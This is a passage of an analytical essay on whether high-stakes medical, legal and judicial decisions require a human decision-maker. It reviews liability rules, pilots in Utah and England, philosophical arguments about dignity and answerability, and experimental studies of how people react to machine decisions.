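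These groups were small and were recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, and the drug program was imaginary. The interviews show physicians' expectations, which may not match what courts decide, and Mansi and Riedl cite earlier research in which physicians misjudged their legal risks. The law is also unsettled. A medical article they quote, in agreement with a 2019 American Medical Association statement, argued that clinicians should not bear full liability for an autonomous AI's diagnosis that they were not comfortable making alone. It argued that the AI's creator should bear that liability. Several legal scholars would instead divide it among physicians, developers, hospitals and others.

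Still, the physicians' expectations matter because they affect how physicians treat patients. Physicians who believe they will carry all the blame may practise defensively, even where the law would spread it more fairly.

### Exceptions in Utah and England

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic could renew some prescriptions without a physician deciding each one. The state can suspend some of its rules for companies that test AI under supervision. At launch, the pilot covered about 190 common drugs that a clinician had already prescribed, and excluded controlled substances such as strong opioids. Physicians were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system could renew prescriptions on its own and pass uncertain cases to a human. Doctronic had malpractice insurance covering the system's decisions.

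Utah thus separated compensation from human judgment. A patient whom the system harmed could claim against an insured company, but might find that no physician had considered the renewal. Pasquale could fairly reply that renewing a blood-pressure tablet rarely involves a value conflict. But a patient may have started to wonder whether a longer life is worth the dizziness the tablet causes, and a system that only checks whether the drug is safe to continue might never detect this.

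England's best-known exception leaves a human more clearly responsible. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The software can draft a reminder letter, prepare the claim and guide the client through to a hearing. It needs the client's approval before each step, and the firm does not let it propose case law because of the particular risk of invented citations. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces, and clients have the same insurance protection as those of any other firm. A business owed £800 by a customer may get help that no traditional firm would provide at a sensible price, as the Susskinds hoped, and still have a solicitor to complain about if something goes wrong.

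Swisher, in *The Right to (Human) Counsel*, would go further and regulate AI lawyers directly. He expects AI to do most legal work eventually, and doubts that a human supervisor could then take real responsibility for it. He imagines a lawyer who comes in twice a week to approve the work of an experienced but unlicensed office manager, who meets the clients, advises them and plans their cases. A disciplinary authority would almost certainly punish the lawyer for inadequate supervision. But if an AI replaced the manager, Swisher thinks regulators would probably accept the arrangement, although the lawyer would know no more about the cases.

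Swisher proposes that experts in legal ethics help to design and audit AI lawyers, that disciplinary bodies employ computer scientists to investigate them, and that the AI or its owners face lawsuits and professional discipline. Penalties for an AI could include restrictions on its use, deactivation for years, or deletion. A few American states already discipline law firms as well as individual lawyers, so punishing something other than a person is not entirely new.

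Deleting a dangerous AI lawyer would protect future clients, as disbarring a dangerous human lawyer does. It would not obviously hold anyone to account, because a program with no career, reputation or fear of deletion loses nothing that matters to it. Its owners could lose money, which would give them a reason to build a better one. But a client who wanted to know why the AI had put candour ahead of loyalty would still need an explanation from someone able to answer for that choice. Swisher suspects that such penalties would not satisfy people who object to AI lawyers, and he would let clients choose a human lawyer for now.

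## The argument that automation disrespects the person served

Pasquale's third claim is that settling a value conflict by machine fails to respect the dignity of the person served. If he is right, something is wrong with the machine's decision even when it is accurate, an insurer covers any harm and the person can appeal. A law can also require a human decision for reasons that have little to do with respect, such as preventing errors or making sure that somebody pays for them.

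The idea that people deserve more than a correct result is much older than computers. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2023) begins with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, hurry from patient to patient, listen to none of them and prescribe without explanation. The doctor who treats free people learns about the illness from the patient and the patient's friends, and prescribes nothing until the patient consents. Plato's speakers think the second method is far better. But both doctors are human, so the passage does not show that a human decision is enough to make a patient feel like more than a case.

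### Susienka's argument

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that what the free patient gets can come only from a moral agent, and that no AI system is one in the relevant sense. The argument concerns decisions such as sentencing a defendant or refusing to pay for life-saving treatment. It has five steps:

1. Some decisions can change a person's life and fall to someone who already has duties to that person, as a doctor has to a patient or a judge to a defendant.
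2. Whoever makes such a decision owes the person recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to anyone simply as a person.
3. Showing that respect requires a moral agent to take up the decision as their own, knowing what it will mean for this person's life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
4. An AI system cannot do this.
5. So a professional who leaves the decision to an AI system denies the person recognition respect, even if the system reaches the same answer as human experts.

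Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. Susienka's objection to automation applies even when the decision is right and everyone knows which doctor or judge was in charge. It therefore differs from the responsibility gap that Matthias described, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

The third step is the most open to dispute. Susienka defends it by pointing out that we would worry about a judge who felt nothing on sending someone to prison for life. Bearing the weight of a decision doesn't require being upset, though. Susienka mainly asks the decision-maker to endorse the judgment and understand its consequences. A calm surgeon can do both, which answers the objection that patients need a surgeon's skill rather than feelings and that some surgeons operate better because they stay calm.

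Many human decisions would fail the same test. Susienka thinks respect is also missing when a group shares responsibility so widely that no member feels responsible. By that standard, the New Jersey judges who wanted an ethics committee to share responsibility for Karen Quinlan's treatment risked leaving it to several people, none of whom felt responsible for it.

Susienka supports the fourth step by arguing that AI systems lack self-consciousness, emotion and human vulnerability. A doctor who advises a patient to stop treatment knows that they will also die one day. Susienka cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. Susienka also cites Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who go further and argue that machines cannot even in principle have the capacities that moral judgment requires, such as moral imagination.

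### One recommendation, delivered three ways

Suppose Helen, the 71-year-old with leukaemia, has to choose between more chemotherapy and going home. A program with her medical records and a full account of what she cares about recommends that she go home, and this is the right advice for her. She could receive this advice in three ways.

In the first, the recommendation appears on a tablet by her bed, with a clear explanation and answers to her questions. In the second, her doctor reads it out. When Helen asks whether the doctor agrees, the doctor says the program is usually right. In the third, the doctor has compared the recommendation with Helen's test results and what she has said about her life, and was prepared to reject it. The doctor tells her, "I think you should go home," and explains why.

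In each case, Helen goes home and lives equally long and comfortably. On Susienka's account, only the doctor who endorses the recommendation shows her recognition respect. A doctor who merely reports the program's conclusion has not acted as a moral agent. This may even be worse than leaving Helen with the tablet, because the doctor is in the room and withholds a judgment he or she owes her.

If Helen has doubts a week later, she can also return to the doctor who endorsed the advice, because that doctor believed it was right for her and can defend that belief. Going home means giving up a one in ten chance of remission, so this doctor may be left with some moral residue over the duty to prolong Helen's life. A doctor who only read out the recommendation may feel sorry for Helen but has made no choice to regret.

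This suggests how Pasquale could get from "someone must choose" to "a human must choose". If every option sacrifices something the patient had a claim to, it seems right that someone should acknowledge the sacrifice as their own doing. Susienka does not limit the argument to value conflicts, but it is most convincing there, since few patients would want a pharmacist to bear the moral weight of a correctly calculated dose.

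The argument is weaker when the person served makes the decision. Helen can think and speak for herself, so the tablet only advises her and she decides. The argument is stronger for a patient like David James, who could not decide. If staff had simply followed a software decision to withhold his treatment, nobody who owed him care would have judged that this was right for him. He might never have known, so the wrong, if there was one, would not be that his feelings were hurt.

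It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a professional has endorsed a recommendation or only passed it on. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI in disputes over unemployment benefits. The program would analyze the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend a ruling. A human referee would sign the ruling or, if they disagreed, revise it, and the department would investigate any discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

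Five minutes may be enough for a referee to endorse a ruling in a simple case, but in a difficult one it would barely be enough to read the evidence. Only disagreement leads to an investigation, so a busy referee has another reason to sign. The claimant would see the same signature whether or not the referee had thought about the case. Susienka expects that people with the power to override AI systems will rarely use it unless their incentives change.

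### What the professional loses

Susienka argues that automating grave decisions also degrades the people who hand them over. Professionals who no longer make such decisions may lose the ability to make them and stop feeling responsible for the results. Susienka has the same worry about citizens. The philosopher John Dewey wrote in 1937 that democracies break down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility", and Susienka fears that this will happen if software acts on predictions of what people want instead of asking them to take part.

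The strongest part of this argument is that people learn about a rule by applying it. The legal scholar Norman Spaulding, whom Susienka quotes, held that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A head teacher who has to exclude a frightened 12-year-old for carrying a penknife may realize that the school's policy on knives is too harsh. A program might apply the policy perfectly, but then nobody would have to face the child. Tasioulas adds a related worry that judges could become worse at checking an AI system's rulings once they no longer decide cases themselves.

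These are predictions about skills and habits, and Susienka offers little evidence for them. They also concern the professional rather than the person served. Helen has no duty to give her doctor practice in moral judgment. Tasioulas reports that Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who favour using algorithms to make decisions more consistent, accept that people in authority dislike losing discretion and may feel like cogs in a machine. That helps explain why professionals resist automation, but it gives patients no more reason to oppose automation than a teacher's wish to keep a salary gives students. The professional's loss matters to patients and students mainly if it leads to worse decisions about them later.

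Susienka concedes that using AI may sometimes be the best option, for example when the alternative is a long delay. People whom the courts have repeatedly treated unfairly may prefer an AI judge, and Susienka does not argue for stopping them. Susienka would let the public choose which decisions to protect, but expects them to concern liberty, health and relationships. The conclusion is therefore that leaving a grave decision to AI involves a moral loss, not that it is always wrong. That is easier to defend, but it doesn't help a hospital decide when the loss is justified.

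### Individuals and statistics

Some people object more to being treated as a statistic than to the machine itself. Susienka complains that an AI system would judge people by their postcodes, their parents' actions or the odds that similar patients recover, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. That claim is too strong. Helen's one in ten chance of remission comes from the experience of other patients, but she would be unwise to ignore it, and a human oncologist would use the same figure.

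The complaint is more persuasive when the decision assigns blame. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, a critical study of that idea, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time, so its owner, from another room, can be 90% confident that it is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would normally have noticed if it had been another colour.

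Suppose a head teacher knows that nine of the ten students in a corridor threw stones, but not which nine. The head is in the position of the laptop's owner. Excluding all ten would be right for nine of them, but the innocent student could fairly complain that nobody had found out what she did. Still, the fault lies in the evidence rather than in who used it, since a human head could make this mistake and a program with a video of the corridor could avoid it. Huq also points out that the state mostly uses machine learning to predict what people will do, not to assign blame for what they did.

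### A decision-maker who could stand in one's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base their defence of human judgment on equality between citizens. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be subject to the same kind of decision themselves. A juror could one day be a defendant, and knowing this should affect how the juror judges. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots are also defendants.

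This argument fits juries better than professionals. An oncologist can get leukaemia and a lawyer can be sued, but Ms. Brown will never again be an eight-year-old who might be sent out of class. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises a deeper objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. Exposing judges to the kind of decision they make serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if the point is to deter cruelty in someone who might enjoy power, a program without that temptation may not need the deterrent.

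Henderson and Brennan-Marquez answer in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), that role reversal makes mercy possible and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Tasioulas, who defends human judges on other grounds, observes that legal rules can be merciful, as when sentencing guidelines allow a lighter sentence for an offender who repents. Software could apply such a guideline. Huq objects that mercy is a gift that nobody is entitled to, so it is a poor basis for a right. However, a defendant with no right to mercy might still have a right to be judged by someone who could show it.

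### Reasons from someone answerable

Tasioulas argues that because people can weigh reasons and plan their lives around the law, officials who apply it should treat them as capable of doing so. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview, he lists three things that an AI judge might fail to provide even if its decisions were better: a justifying explanation, someone answerable for the decision, and the reciprocity and solidarity that are possible when one human judges another. A defendant sent to prison needs a justification he can understand as reasons, and an account of how a program weighted thousands of variables would not provide one.

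AI systems can now write explanations in ordinary language, so answerability has become the more important part of this argument. A fluent explanation, whether from an AI system or a person, may not reveal what produced the decision. For example, a teacher's plausible reasons for each referral may hide a racial pattern. But a principal can confront the teacher with the pattern, and the teacher can feel ashamed and apologize to the students.

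Huq replies that officials often give no reasons at all. Trial judges reject objections to evidence without explanation, and the US Supreme Court does the same when it declines to hear cases. Huq also argues that an algorithm's designers supply its reasons in advance, when they choose its goal and the data it learns from. These are fair points about the state but have less force for professionals. Helen expects her doctor to explain his advice to her, even though she doesn't expect this of the Supreme Court. General reasons that a designer chose years earlier would not tell her why this advice suits her. Tasioulas claims only that his three values count against replacing human judges, not that they settle the matter.

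### The argument from autonomous weapons

Critics of autonomous weapons had already argued from dignity that a machine that selects and kills a person cannot understand the value of the life it takes. Susienka borrows from this literature but thinks professional decisions need separate treatment. In combat, events may move too fast for a human to take back control, and a soldier has no prior duty of care towards an enemy. Doctors and judges usually have time to think and already have particular duties to the people before them.

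That makes it easier to require a human decision in a hospital than on a battlefield. But most people are horrified by the idea of a machine killing someone, partly because killing is horrifying whoever does it. That reaction does not transfer easily to a correct recommendation meant to help a patient.

A human decision can also violate dignity. Huq recounts that Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances, because doing so would treat people as objects. A human minister would have given that order. If the court was right, the passengers' complaint would have been about what the state did to them, and it would have been valid however seriously the minister took the decision.

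### Process and outcome

Richard Susskind would judge any of these processes by what it achieves. In a 2019 book on online courts, which Tasioulas quotes, he applied this outcome-thinking to judges, asking whether machines can deliver decisions at least as good as those of human judges, by whatever method suits machines. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposed a way to test this. If a panel of expert lawyers found an AI system's written judgments at least as persuasive as human ones, the system could in principle replace judges. Its decisions would have to conform to legal rules, but the system would not have to really follow those rules in reaching them.

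Tasioulas thinks it is obvious that process can have value of its own. A woman's wise parent might choose a better husband for her than she would, but she still has reason to make her own choice. Many people would also keep trial by jury even if a panel of experts reached better verdicts. These examples are good answers to Susskind's remark that he struggled to find processes valuable in themselves, but they are less helpful to Susienka. Someone who chooses a husband is running her own life, and jurors are taking part in self-government, but a patient does neither just because a human doctor decides for her.

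*Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) offers a closer comparison, between medical testing and criminal sentencing. Accuracy may be all that matters in a cancer test, so a patient has little reason to care whether a human or a program reads the scan. But something seems to be missing if a robot sentences an offender, even if its sentences are less biased than a judge's. This suggests that how a decision is made matters most when it expresses a judgment about what someone deserves or should give up. Helen's diagnosis is like the scan, but the advice to go home has something in common with a criminal sentence, because it weighs what she stands to lose.

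Even so, the better outcome may sometimes be the more respectful one. Tasioulas reports a study of American asylum cases, cited by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in which applications were randomly assigned to judges. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Someone refused asylum by the first judge might feel more insulted by being assigned that judge by chance than by a program that would have given the same answer on any day. Tasioulas replies that some variation is acceptable, because there may be no single correct way to balance values such as the gravity of an offence and the needs of a defendant's children. That is true, but reasonable disagreement could hardly explain a gap between 5% and 88%.

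Susienka assumes that the human and the machine give equally good answers. Suppose instead that software gives the right recommendation to 95 patients in 100 and doctors working alone give it to 90. A hospital that insisted on doctors would give all 100 patients the chance of recognition, but five more would get the wrong recommendation. Susienka's argument does not settle whether that is too many. Whoever decides has to weigh recognition against accuracy, and neither value determines how much each should count.

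A doctor who studies the software's advice and then endorses it could offer both, provided the doctor does not reject good advice too often. That risk is real, because in studies Huq cites, probation officers who overruled statistical predictions of whether someone would reoffend made the predictions less accurate overall.

### What Huq concludes

Susienka cites Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but Huq argues in his article that there is no general justification for one. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* correctly reports that Huq finds each proposed justification inadequate and would prefer a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

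Huq considers four kinds of justification. The first is accuracy, which often favours machines in tasks both can do. The second is the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons. Huq observes that criminal defendants normally take part through a lawyer, which suggests that the law protects their choice of representative more than their personal involvement. The third is that the state should give reasons and treat people as individuals, which machines may do about as well as officials. The fourth is wider effects, such as the power machine learning gives governments. Huq shares this concern but doubts that individuals could correct the imbalance by each demanding a human decision.

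The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for housing assistance failed because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Her case seems to support letting everyone in her position see a human, but Huq would rather repair the system that misjudged her. Huq argues that people with weak claims would also appeal, that wealthier and better-informed people would probably appeal more often, and that officials would sometimes believe the wrong people. Human review could therefore correct Taylor's case and still increase the total number of errors.

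This is a strong argument about how to design a benefits system, but it doesn't answer Taylor's complaint. She knows that the machine has made a mistake in her case, and a lower error rate in future would not get her housing now. Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning a decision that is based on sound data, meets the industry's standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. Even with that right, somebody would have to hear complaints that a decision fell short of these requirements.

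Huq and Susienka disagree less about professional value conflicts than their conclusions suggest. Huq's argument covers decisions that the state makes in large numbers, where plenty of past data allow good predictions. It excludes many matters that now go to trial, and Huq says that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component. Huq's argument would therefore not cover Alice's choice between loyalty and fairness, or Ms. Brown's between Kate and the class.

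But Huq's reason for this limit was technical. Huq argued that machine learning predicts outcomes and cannot settle moral questions, and expected that to remain true for the foreseeable future. Susienka's reason would still apply if the technology were much better, because it concerns who makes the judgment rather than how good it is.

### Hurried, unwanted and unaffordable professionals

Huq describes encounters with welfare offices and criminal courts in which a powerful stranger quickly ranks someone, airs their failings in public and may dislike them. These encounters are more typical than the ones defenders of human decisions tend to imagine, with a thoughtful doctor or judge. Being judged by an indifferent machine could do less harm to a person's dignity. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to using human failings as an argument for machines, because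 decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Susienka adds that turning to AI means giving up on the effort to treat one another better.

Both replies explain why a good human decision is worth having, but neither shows that a bad human decision is better than one made by software. If Helen's complaint is that nobody took up the decision as their own, an exhausted doctor who has only a minute for the case does not resolve it. Respect would require the hospital to provide a doctor and to give that doctor enough time.

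Some people would rather deal with a machine even when a good professional is available. Huq mentions users of the therapy program Woebot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. A patient with an embarrassing illness might prefer to be diagnosed by a machine for the same reason, and forcing her to see a human for the sake of her dignity would not seem respectful.

The form of the right therefore matters. *The right to human decision*, a conference paper, distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human, and a right that excludes machines from certain decisions. Tasioulas has said he chiefly means a right to have a human decide, not a right of appeal. A right to opt out would let Helen choose between a human and the tablet, whereas excluding machines would override her preference.

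Letting the person served choose works less well when a professional has duties to several people. Kate's parents might think Ms. Brown is biased against her and want a program to decide whether she stays in the room. Her classmates' parents might trust only Ms. Brown. The decision affects all the children, so one family cannot waive the others' claim to a human decision.

For many people, the alternative to a machine is no help at all. Tasioulas cites OECD research finding that only 46% of the world's population lives under the protection of the law. The backlog of court cases is about 30 million in India and 100 million in Brazil. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer would not lose recognition by getting advice from software, because she would have had no lawyer to recognize her.

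Susienka accepts that AI may be the best option in such cases but warns that a temporary solution can become permanent. Once a government relies on software to help poor tenants, it has less reason to train and pay people to do it. The result could resemble Plato's city, where free people had doctors who talked to them and slaves had doctors who did not. This is a good reason to keep funding human help, but not to withhold the software in the meantime.

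### Whether "dignity" adds anything

Huq warns against relying on the word "dignity" without a theory of what it means. A 2011 survey found that justices of the US Supreme Court had used it in five senses, including equality, liberty and the status of institutions. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer suspected that moralists used it to hide their lack of any real basis for morals. Many supposed insults to dignity in automated decisions are also errors, biases, secret procedures or missing appeals, and calling them that is usually more useful. Susienka prefers a broad idea of dignity because it draws attention to several concerns at once, but that breadth makes it harder to say exactly when someone has been wronged.

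The ordinary complaints don't apply in any of the three versions of Helen's case, because the recommendation is correct, she can get an explanation whenever she wants one from the tablet or the doctor who endorsed it, and she is free to refuse. But in the tablet and messenger versions, nobody with a duty to care for her makes a judgment on her behalf. We can describe what is missing without mentioning dignity.

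A sceptic may call the difference a matter of comfort. Huq suggests that the demand for human review may be little more than an "aesthetic preference", and that people who grow up with machine decisions may find them normal. Patients like David James are the best test of this, because comfort cannot explain why it should matter to them who decided. Anyone who thinks it makes no difference to such a patient whether a person judged the case, as long as the treatment was right, should reject Susienka's third step, while anyone who thinks a machine's decision would still have wronged him has a reason to accept it. No further fact about his illness or the software would establish either view.

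### If an AI system became a moral agent

Susienka accepts that many AI systems are agents in a basic sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but sees no reason to think that they will become capable of self-reflection or recognition. Progress in AI could prove this forecast wrong. It is less likely to undermine the claim by Purves and colleagues that machines can never make moral judgments, but that claim depends on disputed views about what moral judgment requires.

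Susienka also argues that even if an AI system could bear the moral weight of a decision, humans might be wrong to hand that decision to something that lacks the obligations people have to one another. This second argument is less convincing. A locum doctor who has never met Helen acquires duties to her by taking over her care. If an AI system could truly understand and accept such duties, it is unclear why taking on her case would not create them too. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's standard would be harder to meet, because the system would also have to be subject to the kind of decision it made.

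A patient might have trouble telling whether a system had reached that point. Susienka notes that people already form attachments to chatbots and may wrongly believe that a program can recognize them. Helen's tablet could say it understood what she was giving up, in the same words as a doctor who meant it.

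## Experiments on how people react to machine decisions

Patients can say how a program's decision makes them feel even if they cannot tell whether it understands what they are giving up. Researchers study these reactions by describing the same decision to everyone and changing only who made it. Half the participants might read that a doctor refused a patient an operation, and the other half that a computer did, for the same reasons and with the same result. If researchers assign the versions at random, a large difference between the two groups' ratings must come from what participants think of the decision-maker.

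The results are evidence about people's experience and trust, but they don't show whether anybody wronged them. A patient like David James could be wronged without feeling insulted, and a job applicant may resent a rejection from a program that treated her fairly. Most participants also read about imaginary people and have nothing of their own at stake.

### The early experiments

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of online participants in the United States and Canada, most with about 240 people. In several, a child hit by a car will probably be paralysed for life unless he has an operation, which has a 5% chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents, so either a doctor or a computer system must decide. Participants rated how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to choose, from 1 to 5. Even when told that the operation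 had cured the child, they rated the doctor 3.43 and the computer 2.71. The gap was wider for parole decisions, at 3.42 for a human committee and 1.80 for a machine.

Much of the difference was associated with a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. But giving HealthComp an expressive voice and having it claim emotions did not make it significantly more acceptable. Keeping a human in charge did more to increase acceptance. When 100 people chose who should decide about Jason, 64 wanted Dr Jones to decide with HealthComp's advice, 32 wanted him to decide alone and 4 wanted HealthComp to decide.

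Evidence of skill also made people more willing to accept HealthComp when they could compare it with a doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose HealthComp over the doctor, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%. People who read about only one decision-maker did not find HealthComp significantly more acceptable at 95% than at 75%. Judging one decision-maker alone may be closer to real life, since patients rarely see two success rates side by side.

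In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on algorithmic decisions and found that participants worried about arbitrariness, generalization and indignity. The style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles, so Binns and colleagues doubted that there is one best way to explain such a decision.

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) gave the name "uniqueness neglect" to a similar worry, that a machine will overlook what is particular about a patient. People were less likely to use automated healthcare and would pay less for it, and those who thought themselves unusual resisted it most. The worry disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalized, when the AI only supported a human's decision, or when the patient was somebody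 else. The last result is a reason for caution about the whole field, because people may object less to machine decisions about strangers than to those about themselves. In a reply to critics, Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) wrote that resistance to AI is one consideration among several, such as cost and performance, and that people do not always reject AI.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that people resist medical AI partly because it seems like a black box and partly because they overestimate how well they understand a human doctor's decisions.

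### Hearings before a machine

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked whether better procedures could make up for having a machine as judge. In their first experiment, 1,710 Americans read about John Smith, who loses in every version. He fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, is denied bail on a drug charge or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

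Participants rated the algorithm's procedure as less fair than a human's by 0.47 points on a scale from 1 to 7. A hearing raised ratings by about 0.30 and understandable reasoning by about 0.31, and neither effect differed reliably between humans and machines. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58. But participants thought an algorithm that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision was about as fair as a human judge who did neither.

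The researchers also estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained about 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective explained 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a voice only 2%. If these estimates are right, people mainly suspect that machines make worse decisions, and the gap could close as machines improve. The gap would then be poor evidence for Susienka's view that a machine's decision lacks something even when it is correct. But the estimates depend on strong assumptions that nobody can verify. The researchers also did not ask whether the judge had taken up the decision as their own, which is what Susienka thinks matters.

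### A brief look by a human

A court can also have a judge review a program's recommendation. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this arrangement, in which 7,651 participants assessed decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants again thought that an algorithm was less fair than a human, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal.

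For Susienka, it matters a great deal whether the judge studies the recommendation or skims it, but the participants hardly distinguished the two. Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), a summary of an earlier stage of the research, explains that some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one. The participants therefore knew more about the review than claimants would under Nevada's plan, where they would see only the referee's signature.

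Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Their result gives some experimental support to Green's criticism of oversight policies. An agency could win public confidence by having an official glance at each case, without improving any decisions. The Nation (2026) makes a similar complaint about robot judges, arguing that trying to make people feel fairly treated is only an attempt to change how they feel. That criticism is fair when a review is not meant to change anything, but it is too harsh on hearings, because a program that takes account of what John says may correct a mistake.

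Even reviewers who try to think independently may find it difficult to do so. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment with 18 moral dilemmas, found that AI recommendations with explanations swayed people about as much as social pressure from other humans did, while recommendations without explanations had less influence. A doctor who reads the program's persuasive case for sending Helen home may sincerely endorse a view they would not have reached without it.

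Human review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. The Tinbergen Institute describes earlier results in which Black participants also saw a smaller difference between human and robot courts than White participants did. This may be because Black participants had less confidence in human judges to begin with, which would fit Susienka's concession that people whom courts have treated unfairly may prefer a machine.

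### What job applicants choose for themselves

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, avoided two weaknesses of the earlier work. Their participants were 1,919 Americans looking for work, who could easily imagine facing the decision themselves, and the researchers told them how often each system made mistakes. Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in six ways, including whether the AI decided alone and whether the system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.

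| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

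Having a human make the decision affected people's choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. Wang and colleagues caution that these figures are not rates of exchange. They are also averages, so a minority with strong views can influence them.

The experiment was mainly designed to find out why applicants value such safeguards. If they want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should want it more when mistakes are common. A system with a 10% error rate wrongly rejects 10 of 100 qualified applicants, and one with a 30% error rate wrongly rejects 30. An appeal that reversed half of those errors would help 5 people in the first case and 15 in the second. Yet the option to appeal raised a system's chances by about the same amount at every error rate. Before looking at the data, the researchers had decided to treat a change in this effect of up to 5 percentage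 points as negligible, and they could rule out a change of more than 3.

The values of the bias audit and the option of a human from the start also stayed within the 5-point limit. The value of having a human make the final decision did not pass this test, so it may have varied with the error rate, but the researchers found no support for it rising as errors become more common.

This is good evidence that people want more from a procedure than a correct result, and it counts against the prediction that greater accuracy alone will make machine decisions acceptable. Huq would rather give people a right to better decisions than a right to human decisions, but these applicants did not treat fewer errors as a substitute for an appeal.

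Applicants may instead have counted human review as a good feature without calculating how many mistakes it would fix, since the descriptions said that it was available but not how well it worked. They were also choosing between descriptions in a short online task, not applying for real jobs. And a recruiter owes an applicant much less than a doctor owes a patient, so the results do not show how much more or less patients would care.

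### When people prefer the machine

People may trust a machine more than a human when the human has something to gain. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish making a moral decision from enforcing a moral rule that somebody else has already set. In one of their studies, 259 people read about a company that checked whether its athletic shoes were ethically made. Either an AI system or a human executive did the checking, with the same ethical training and tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, their intention to buy the shoes averaged 4.88 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive. A study of 396 Australian students had a similar result for both milk and T-shirts.

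The difference was larger in a study in which 299 participants rated a bank. They gave it 5.24 when an AI enforced its ethical standards and 4.21 when a human did, on a measure that combined whether the enforcement was appropriate with whether they would bank there. They also suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36 for the human). In a further study, participants who read that the checker had previously put profit ahead of ethics still suspected the AI less than the human.

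These comparisons favoured the machine because participants knew that the companies rewarded executives for profits. That gives the executives a conflict of interest, which is different from a value conflict. So the results fit Pasquale's argument better than they first appear to. People may welcome a machine that applies a settled rule impartially and still want a human to decide what the rule should be, or when to make an exception. But the participants were customers judging a company. Someone judged by a program, such as a 12-year-old excluded for carrying a penknife, might value its consistency less.

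A paper by Laakasuo, discussed in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*, suggests that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human professional to disobey for the sake of a patient's autonomy. The institute is unsure whether the finding is reliable. If it is, a general aversion to machines making moral decisions cannot explain it.

Experiments with money suggest that people also care about whose interests a machine gives up. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments, with 2,658 participants in total, on language models that act on a person's behalf. In one game, a player proposes how to divide some money, and if a second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. Participants thought it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a language model than the same offer from a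 human. But they thought it more appropriate to reject a generous offer if a language model had made it. They did not similarly object to a model that rejected offers for someone. A client might likewise let software turn down a poor settlement but object if it gave away too much of the client's money.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

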